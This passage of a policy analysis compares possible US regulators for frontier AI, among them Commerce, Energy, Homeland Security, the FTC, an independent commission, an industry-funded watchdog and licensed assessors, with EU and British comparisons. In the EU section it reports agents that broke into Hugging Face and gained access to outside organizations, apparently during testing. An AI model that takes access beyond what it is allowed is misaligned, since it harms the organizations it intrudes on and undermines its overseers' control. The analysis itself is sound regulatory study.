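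The force also lacks the powers of a regulator. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, but cannot write binding rules for private companies or fine them. To stop a release, Clayton would have to persuade another department to act. He does have experience as a regulator, since he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020.

Security agencies also buy AI from developers for their own use, which the other candidates mostly do not. An agency may be lenient with a supplier it depends on. It may also let a contract dispute bias it against a supplier on safety questions.

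The Department of Homeland Security is the security body most likely to get a formal role. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the department 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, but would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

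The bill's coverage is narrower than its fines suggest. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and, when the company offers the system to others, only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the earnings test would exempt a new model during its first months on the market, since it would have no earnings from the previous year. Larkspur takes in about $2 billion a year, but if it released its model in summer and users found a way around the filter in September, Homeland Security might have no power to act. Treating successive versions as one system would remove most of this exemption.

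The department's mission suits some of the work. It helps defend power grids, pipelines and government networks from attack, so it would hear the complaints if an AI agent disabled one. It would probably be strict about cyberattacks and physical sabotage. It deals with AI developers less often than Commerce does, which makes it less likely to favor them but also less able to judge their claims.

### Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission

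Treasury is an unlikely lead regulator, but it has influence over the more likely candidates. It has no counterpart to CAISI and cannot approve or halt a model, but it can impose sanctions, and it chairs the committee that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. In July, MeriTalk reported that the administration was considering sanctions against Chinese firms suspected of distilling American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one.

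The Treasury secretary is responsible for economic growth and for a financial system that a large cyberattack could stop. The department would therefore probably be strict about a model that could break into banks and lenient about most others, especially when a halt would alarm investors. It deals regularly with banks and markets, which have reasons to want strict regulation, as targets of attacks, and lenient regulation, as backers of AI companies.

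The FTC has real powers, but they are poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It can demand documents and sue companies over deceptive or unfair practices. If Larkspur advertised its filter as reliable while knowing about the hole in it, the FTC could sue for deception. If Larkspur had made no promises, the commission would have to prove that releasing the model was unfair, which means showing a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. That case could take years, and the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offense of this kind.

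Most of its staff are lawyers and economists, with a small group of technologists. It serves no single industry, so it lacks some of the loyalties that Commerce and Energy have. It would probably be strict about fraud, chatbots that harm children and misuse of personal data, and have little to say about weapons.

The FTC's recent conduct on state AI laws doesn't fit that picture of a strict consumer agency. On July 1, 2026, the commission, which has five seats, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The president had asked for a statement on the subject in an executive order. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President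 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Political direction seems to have influenced the commission more than its traditional mission did, much as new leaders mattered more than the mission when they revived the agency after 1969.

Under a bill summarized by the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, the FTC would write rules on minimum safeguards, while developers would report on catastrophic risk to the Department of Homeland Security. This split assigns each agency harms that already fall within its mission, but it would also need a way to handle a model that could cause both kinds of harm.

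### The candidates side by side

The last column below is a prediction from mission, staff and clients. It assumes that each body makes its own decisions.

| | Mission | Technical staff | Powers over a model | Clients in industry | Likely strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Economic growth, with some security duties | A small, expert testing center | Export controls; halt orders under the FRONTIER Act | AI developers, chipmakers, exporters | Strict on foreign access; lenient on domestic release |
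| Energy | Energy, science and nuclear weapons | Thousands of laboratory scientists, few of them specialists in frontier AI | None now; compulsory evaluation under Hawley–Blumenthal | Supercomputing partners, data centers | Strict on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons; lenient on research tools |
| Treasury | Growth, financial stability and sanctions | No testing center for frontier AI | Sanctions; review of foreign investment | Banks and investors | Strict on attacks against banks; otherwise lenient |
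| Intelligence agencies and Pentagon | National security and an American lead in AI | Strong on cyberattacks, mostly classified | Purchasing; no general power over developers | AI companies as suppliers | Strict on theft and foreign use; lenient on useful weapons |
| Homeland Security | Protecting the country and its infrastructure | Cyber defenders | Shutdown orders under the Lieu–Moran bill | Owners of infrastructure | Strict on cyberattacks and sabotage; little attention to fraud |
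| FTC | Consumer protection and competition | Lawyers and economists, few technologists | Investigations and lawsuits | No single industry | Strict on fraud and harm to children; weak on weapons |

None of these bodies is strict on everything, so a country that chose one as its lead regulator would need another to watch for the harms the first tended to miss.

### June 2026: who decided

In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. These decisions illustrate a problem raised in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which argues that without a clear statutory framework, governments and developers may be uncertain how to manage advanced systems.

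Commerce formally made the decision on Anthropic, using export controls, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, until recently his AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent; several business leaders; and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Politico's list of those who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos also included the national cyber director and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but not Fall, the head of the testing center.

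Fall was still involved. He had been briefed on what the Anthropic model could do, and on the Monday after the White House's first response he held technical meetings with the company and administration officials. But his office's tests seem to have had little influence. Transformer also notes that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published with these models list several weaknesses that Britain's institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found less, or its findings may just have stayed secret.

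A mission to promote industry explains how the episode ended, with Bessent and Wiles pressing Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access and the deputy director of the National Economic Council pushing for terms that were easier on the industry. But it does not explain why Commerce, a department devoted to economic growth, had blocked an American company's leading product in the first place.

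A security mission explains the block better, since the models were powerful enough to worry people whose job is cyber defense. But a security regulator should have relied heavily on the test results. Another possible explanation is a grudge against Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) cites a UPI report that the restrictions followed a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the company's models. The White House had also removed Burns two months earlier for his past at Anthropic. However, the delay to GPT-5.6 counts against a grudge as the whole explanation, since OpenAI had no part in that dispute.

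According to press reports, the date of reopening depended more on who was winning the argument than on what the tests found. This is evidence against the more charitable reading, that officials were sensibly waiting for more information. But the journalists' sources may have wanted to look influential, and the center's unpublished assessment might support a different account.

Commerce's treatment of computer chips supports the same conclusion. By May 11, the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then, Lau and colleagues report. The administration had decided to allow such sales in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. About a month later, Commerce used export controls against Anthropic. The department had the same mission and the same kind of legal power in both cases,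 yet it was lenient about selling chips to a rival and strict about an American model. The White House's wishes predict both decisions better than Commerce's mission does.

The events of June fit neither a promotion mission nor a security mission very well. When a decision is important enough to reach the president's staff, his advisers may matter more than the department that signs the order. A department's mission probably matters more in routine work, such as judging whether a safety framework is adequate or which assessor deserves a license, because the White House doesn't have time to follow hundreds of those decisions.

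The comparison slightly favors Commerce over the other existing candidates, but not in its present form. Commerce has the best access to models and already has testers, whereas Energy would have an equally serious conflict of missions and the intelligence agencies would bring secrecy. But the July bill leaves those testers outside the new office and gives the office no money of its own. Restoring the June draft's funding and merging the testing center into the office would probably improve the regulator's judgment more than moving the job to Energy or Homeland Security. Energy's laboratories could then run the classified weapons tests, and the FTC could keep responsibility for consumer fraud.

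### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Time is short for all of them. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, and that it might join 11 other AI bills in a single package for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu also wants his shutdown bill passed before January. If it isn't, he will be better placed to push for it afterward, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

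The new majorities cannot legislate alone. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all of them vote, and most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. Any new regulator therefore needs Republican support, and probably President Trump's signature. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements, and might be more willing to sign a bill that gave the power to a department he controls than one that gave it to an independent commission.

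In the House, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act in November. Beyer and Moran are also among the leaders of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and aims to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems fail. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees Commerce, introduced a bill in 2024 with Republicans and another Democrat. It would have written the department's AI Safety Institute into law to develop voluntary standards and tests, with no power to stop a release. Her committee approved the bill, but the full Senate never voted on it.

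Congressional committees also have an interest in which regulator is chosen. The committee that writes the law will usually go on to question the agency's officials at hearings, so the choice would also decide whether those hearings focus on business or on attacks. The House sent the FRONTIER Act mainly to its Energy and Commerce Committee and partly to the Science Committee, and it sent the shutdown bill to Homeland Security. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI as of October. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. The choice between Commerce and Homeland Security may therefore depend partly on which committee moves first.

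## Creating a new commission or an industry-funded watchdog

Every existing agency would bring an older mission to frontier AI. Congress could avoid this by creating a commission with no other job, letting the industry fund its own watchdog, or licensing private firms to do most of the assessing. But each design still gives someone influence over the people assessing the models: the president in a commission, the member companies in an industry body, and the paying clients in a private market.

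### An independent commission

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would start by creating an agency to license powerful AI projects and take licenses away when necessary, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. OpenAI and Microsoft then made a similar request to the Commerce Department. Google preferred strengthening existing agencies, with NIST advising them, according to the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?*.

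Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which a new independent body would run a licensing system and could audit companies (Crowell & Moring, *Oversight of AI*). Both the senators and Altman later moved away from the idea. Blumenthal and Hawley's 2025 bill gave the work to the Energy Department. In May 2025, Altman asked senators for regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier testimony.

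A commission is independent if its members can decide against the president's wishes and keep their jobs. Congress has usually tried to ensure this by giving a commission several members with fixed terms, often limiting how many can come from one party, and letting the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The FTC's statute, for example, gives its five commissioners seven-year terms and lets the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

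The U.S. Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In March 2025, President Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices ruled against her. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. They also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners.

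The ruling directly covers only the FTC, but its reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counts three activities as executive: making rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house, and suing on the government's behalf. A commission that set safety standards, fined developers or ordered halts would do at least one of these.

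The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, when five justices stopped the president from immediately removing one of its governors. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the majority relied on a tradition, going back to the first national banks, of keeping monetary policy away from politicians. An AI commission would have no comparable history to support the same protection.

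Congress may still have two narrower options. The Court did not reject the idea that members of an agency with no executive power can be protected from dismissal, so Congress might still protect a commission that only tested models and published the results. The Court also did not decide whether judges on specialist bodies such as the Tax Court can keep their protection. If they can, Congress might also protect a tribunal that heard appeals against halt orders. Both options are untested and would leave the main decisions with officials whom the president could dismiss.

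### Voting rules as a substitute

Congress can still require the Senate to confirm commissioners. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority, for a commission to act. If an AI commission had five members, no more than three from one party, and needed four votes for any decision, the president's party could not act without at least one vote from outside it.

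Letting two members block a decision could make the commission strict or lenient, depending on what happened without a decision. If models could go on sale unless the commission stopped them, two members could keep dangerous models on the market by blocking a halt order. If every model needed approval, two members could block a release.

The president could also dismiss the two minority members and leave their seats empty, and the other three could not act without them. A president who disliked halt orders might welcome that. But if every model needed approval, an idle commission would freeze all releases, and developers would press the president to fill the seats. The voting rule therefore offers more protection in an approval system, though it could also produce more false refusals. In either system, it could slow an urgent decision, such as the one on Larkspur's filter.

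### Whether a commission is worth the wait

The approval formula predicts that a commission with only a safety mission, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would be strict. After *Slaughter*, however, this prediction is more reliable for routine work, such as judging safety frameworks, than for a halt order that the president opposes.

The strongest objection to a new commission is the time it would take to start. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened within months, but it inherited its staff and its licensing law. An AI commission would inherit CAISI's small team at most. It would have to wait for the Senate to confirm its members, then hire staff and write rules, while developers released several generations of models. Congress could reduce the delay by letting Commerce enforce temporary rules and then transferring CAISI's testers to the commission.

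Critics in 2023 also argued that one AI agency would either spread itself too thin or write rules too general to be useful, because AI in a hospital has little in common with AI in a truck. This is a good argument against a regulator for all AI, but a weak one against a commission that oversees only a few frontier developers.

A commission still has one advantage over an office in Commerce, because no secretary with a growth target would run it. That advantage is smaller than it was in 2023, while building an agency from nothing is still about as hard. A country whose courts still protect commissioners from dismissal would have a stronger case for creating one.

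### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body with legal powers over US stockbrokers. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join it. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it, mainly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules, inspects it and hears appeals.

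Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. But critics worry that public members develop conflicts of interest over time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The evidence from brokers on how well the system works is mixed. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found that 7% of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those who were let go found new jobs in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. FINRA published the records that made the study possible, yet firms kept hiring advisers with a history of misconduct. The study does not compare FINRA with a government regulator, so it can't show that the SEC alone would have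 done better.

An industry body has good reason to punish a member whose scandal would embarrass the others, but less reason to forbid something they all do. An industry-funded watchdog for frontier AI would therefore probably be strict with a reckless newcomer and lenient about practices the leading developers share, such as using powerful models inside the company before outsiders have tested them.

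Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than stockbroking. If six developers funded a watchdog equally, any one of them could threaten to leave and cut its budget by a sixth. Compulsory membership and fees would remove that threat, but the staff would still know every company that funded them.

A private watchdog would also need the government's help to stop a release. In November 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI watchdog that tried to ban a model on its own authority could face the same legal challenge. Since *Slaughter* probably lets the president dismiss SEC commissioners at will, SEC supervision would not keep an AI watchdog out of politics.

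### The Hassabis plan and the Treasury proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body modeled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, it would be required before releasing a model in the United States.

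Independent technical experts would sit on the board, and the industry would pay for staff and computing. The body would develop its tests with government agencies and the national laboratories. Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg report that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. Officials hoped to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and developers frustrated by the government's unpredictable decisions in June. They had not settled how to fund the regulator, what tests it would run, or what exactly the SEC would do. Meanwhile, David Sacks, who still advised the president on technology, complained that America was "tying itself in knots",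 partly through calls for government approval of models.

Developers who pay for a regulator may still want it to be reasonably strict, because a trusted review could protect them from sudden government orders. But they also benefit from rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. Thirty days is also a short time for testing, and in Carpenter and Ting's theory, short testing times favor large companies over small ones.

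The Council on Foreign Relations article considers a FINRA-style body reasonable if Congress designs it well. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Their first condition is to separate three functions from the start, both in organization and in funding:

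- Only money from outside the industry should pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested".
- Industry money should go to shared testing equipment, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons.
- The evaluation of models should be separate from both.

This would stop developers from paying for the definition of safety, but it would leave open who pays the evaluators who apply it. A vague standard gives those evaluators a lot of discretion, so their funding matters too.

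The paper also raises problems that FINRA never had. An AI watchdog's findings could be national secrets, and its access to every leading developer's unreleased models would make it a prime target for spies. Developers now grant access release by release, under confidentiality agreements, so a watchdog without guaranteed access could examine only what they chose to show it. Foreign governments may be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for. Researchers have no settled way to measure a model's dangers, so even an honest watchdog could give false reassurance.

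Neither plan has become law. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a much weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. FINRA can expel a broker who ignores its rules, but a developer that ignored the accord would not break any law. The accord might still have some legal effect, because the FTC could sue a company for deception if it falsely advertised that it was following the terms.

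### Licensed private assessors

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a market in regulation, in which the government chooses the goal and private firms choose how to meet it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the regulated companies. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, while industry standard-setters lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

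In banking, for example, the government might set a maximum rate at which AI systems may approve fraudulent transactions. It would license private regulators that showed they could meet the target, and every bank would have to hire one. A private regulator might build software that continuously sampled a bank's transactions. The government would audit the results and could revoke the license of a private regulator that missed the target.

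Judging private regulators by their results works best for harms that happen often. If one regulator's banks let through twice as much fraud as another's, officials would notice within months. For catastrophes, a difference between regulators could take decades to show. Suppose a careful assessor's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless assessor's clients have a 3% chance. After ten years, there is still about a 74% chance that the careless assessor's clients have caused no disasters. Governments would therefore have to judge AI assessors by their methods, or by how often testers can break the safeguards they approved. Both require the technical knowledge that governments were supposed to be able to do without under this plan.

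*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that met a private body's safety standard would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by their customers. If Larkspur were certified and a criminal got around its filter, the victims might be unable to sue the company. Ball proposes certifying whole companies rather than individual models because developers update their models almost every week.

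Developers would join Ball's system only if the legal protection were worth more to them than the cost of meeting a certifier's demands. This limits how strict the system can become, especially for developers that do not expect to lose a lawsuit. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a lenient certifier would still be selling valuable legal protection.

Two California bills from 2025 contain parts of these ideas. SB 813 proposed legal protection for developers that passed a review by a state-approved private body, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

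According to the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, the federal FRONTIER Act requires a developer to hire a verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department if the developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that outside audits already had support from both large developers and safety advocates. That support may make this design the easiest to pass.

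### How assessors could compete on leniency

Letting the developer choose its assessor could weaken the system even without bribery. Suppose four licensed assessors offer to review Larkspur. Each explains its methods before signing a contract, so Larkspur can guess which would accept a filter that misses some dangerous answers. It chooses the most lenient one that still looks respectable. The strict assessors lose business, so some relax their methods to win it back, and the rest shrink or close.

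A license that the government can revoke gives the assessor a reason to be strict, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the contract with Larkspur is worth $30 million in future profit and a strict verdict creates a 50% chance of losing it. Strictness then costs the assessor $15 million on average. If its license is worth $100 million across all its clients, and there is a 2% chance that an accident exposes a lenient verdict and ends the license, leniency costs only $2 million on average.

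| Who chooses the assessor | Average cost of a strict verdict | Average cost of a lenient verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $15 million | $2 million |
| The government | Nothing | $2 million |
| The developer, but the government retests one model in five | $15 million | About $22 million |

Government assignment removes the reward for leniency, because Larkspur can no longer switch to another assessor. Retesting leaves the choice with Larkspur but makes the assessor much more likely to lose its license for a lenient verdict. The last row assumes that government testers always catch a bad verdict. If they caught only half, leniency would cost the assessor about $12 million and would be profitable again.

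Banning fees that depend on the verdict would not remove assessors' incentive to be lenient, because a developer such as Larkspur could pay the full fee for a strict verdict and hire a different assessor the next year. A draft federal bill would allow developers to pay assessors as long as the fee does not depend on the verdict, according to a Reuters report relayed by Iran's Mehr News Agency (2026).

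The best evidence on assigning auditors to companies comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

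The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment alone would achieve. Measuring smoke is also easier than measuring the danger of an AI model. But the experiment shows that ordinary commercial pressure can corrupt an audit market, and that a government can repair much of the damage without replacing the auditors.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend several other protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a favorable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards with government approval and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

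Even an honest assessor can offer only limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, the highest of which could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels impossible for now and the lowest the best current practice. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days because developers keep changing their systems.

Too few assessors would also be a problem. Amuse on X imagines a market in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. The FRONTIER Act requires Congress's auditors to study the assessor market every year, but the newsletter argues that a report on a shortage would come too late. It proposes that assessors publish waiting times and explain refusals, and that developers be able to take their test results to another assessor. Letting developers transfer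 their results would help a company stuck in a queue, but it would also make it easier to leave a strict assessor.

Assigning assessors to companies also has drawbacks. An assessor with a guaranteed client has less reason to work quickly, and an official could send the harshest assessor to a company the president disliked. Deadlines would help with delay, and random assignment from a pool of qualified firms would largely prevent favoritism. Random assignment would be nearly useless with only two or three firms, however, so assignment will work better once the market has grown.

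### Review by government staff

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants government employees to review powerful AI models. He argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. In November 2026, he and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would check whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

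The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. President Trump's June 2 executive order also offers developers a government review of up to 30 days, but that review is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Senator Maria Cantwell has released a framework that also looks to a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

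Government reviewers would not lose income by refusing to approve a model. They could also check it against classified information about what hostile states are trying to build, which gives them a clear advantage over any private assessor on weapons and cyberattacks.

The NSA would share the drawbacks of other security agencies, including secret findings that are hard to challenge. The bill also lets a developer release a model if the government does not finish its review on time, a rule like the one for new drugs under the 1938 law. A president who opposed strict reviews could therefore weaken them by leaving posts vacant.

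| Design | Who judges | Is it compulsory? | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An external auditor | No | No legal penalty |
| Ball's proposal | A private certifier | No | The developer gets no protection from lawsuits |
| Hassabis plan | An industry-funded body | Later | The developer may be unable to release the model in the United States, once the scheme is compulsory |
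| FRONTIER Act | A licensed assessor | For the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the model |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill | The NSA | Yes | The developer must generally follow the agency's recommendations before release |

Congress could combine the last two designs. Private assessors would do the continuous work inside companies, because that work would need more staff than the government is likely to hire soon. Government testers would handle classified questions and recheck a random sample of the assessors' verdicts. In the invented example, retesting one model in five made leniency unprofitable, but only because the government testers caught every mistake. Even a system that relies mainly on private assessors would therefore need a capable government testing team.

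## Where other governments and US states have placed the job

Congress is still choosing among these designs, but several other governments have decided. The European Union, South Korea and Japan gave the job to officials who also promote AI, and Britain put its testing institute in a department that promotes AI too. China's lead agency polices the internet. Three American states chose emergency managers or a financial regulator. These bodies have short records, but the records allow a first check on whether regulators that also promote AI are more lenient in practice.

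### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded its AI Office in January 2024, according to *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The office is part of the Commission's digital department, which also funds AI research and supports European AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, therefore has to both regulate AI and make Europe less dependent on foreign AI. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, gives the Commission the job of supervising frontier models in order to pool expertise at the European level. That explains why the 27 member states don't each supervise these models, but not why the office is in a department that also promotes AI.

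The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need approval before releasing a model.

These duties began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a company just for refusing to supply information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that fines for inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For Larkspur, with revenue of about $2 billion a year,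 the maximum would be about $60 million.

The office sent its first formal requests for information within four weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of recipients. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies had to explain their training data and copyright compliance because they had not published a detailed summary of the data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

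In October, Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient.

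Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the rules broadly, saying they do not apply during a test but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. An agency inclined to be lenient with developers could have accepted the narrower reading and avoided a court case. Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

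However, both companies are American. A department that promotes European AI loses little by questioning them, and might help their European rivals. Its treatment of Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a better test of its strictness. Mistral has signed the same voluntary code of practice as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the news site Arab 48, so the office could hold all three to the same commitments.

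There are also signs of leniency. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if these fail. Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes its supervision before August as very cooperative. He represents AI companies, so he was well placed to see this. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software, and they now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. But the proposal tied the delay to technical standards that were not ready, and it left the office's powers over frontier models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

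The department has been tougher in enforcing an older law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under that law. The next month it opened another investigation of X over sexualized images made with the company's Grok tool (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). X is American too, but the fine shows that a department with a promotional mission can punish a large technology company once it has had a few years to build cases.

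A staff shortage may limit the office more than its mission does. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Professor Abate, who specializes in verifying AI-enabled systems, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It can also consult a panel of 60 outside scientists. The office still needs its own engineers to check the answers it receives, although advisers can help officials choose what to ask.

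### Britain: a strong tester without powers

Britain's AI Security Institute has a similar host, but no regulatory law backs it. The government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, building on a frontier AI taskforce in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department also has to help British technology companies grow and bring AI into public services.

In February 2025 the department replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. It said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. Anthropic is one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

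The institute does not seem to have suffered from this conflict. Transformer reports that the institute gives its findings to British regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends the country's networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The Commerce Department, which also has an interest in growth, houses the institute's American counterpart, a testing center with far less money and influence. The type of department therefore does not determine how well a government supports its testers.

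Still, the institute has never had to make decisions that would test its host department's priorities. It cannot halt a model or fine a developer, and it depends on voluntary access, so a company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Its record therefore doesn't show whether the department would let the institute block a product from a company it was trying to attract to Britain.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. British regulators each deal with AI in their own field, such as privacy or communications. A government update on AI that month listed no bill on frontier models. If a bill comes, ministers could turn the institute into the regulator, which would keep its expertise, but developers might stop trusting it. They could instead create a separate body that relied on the institute's tests.

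### South Korea, Japan and China

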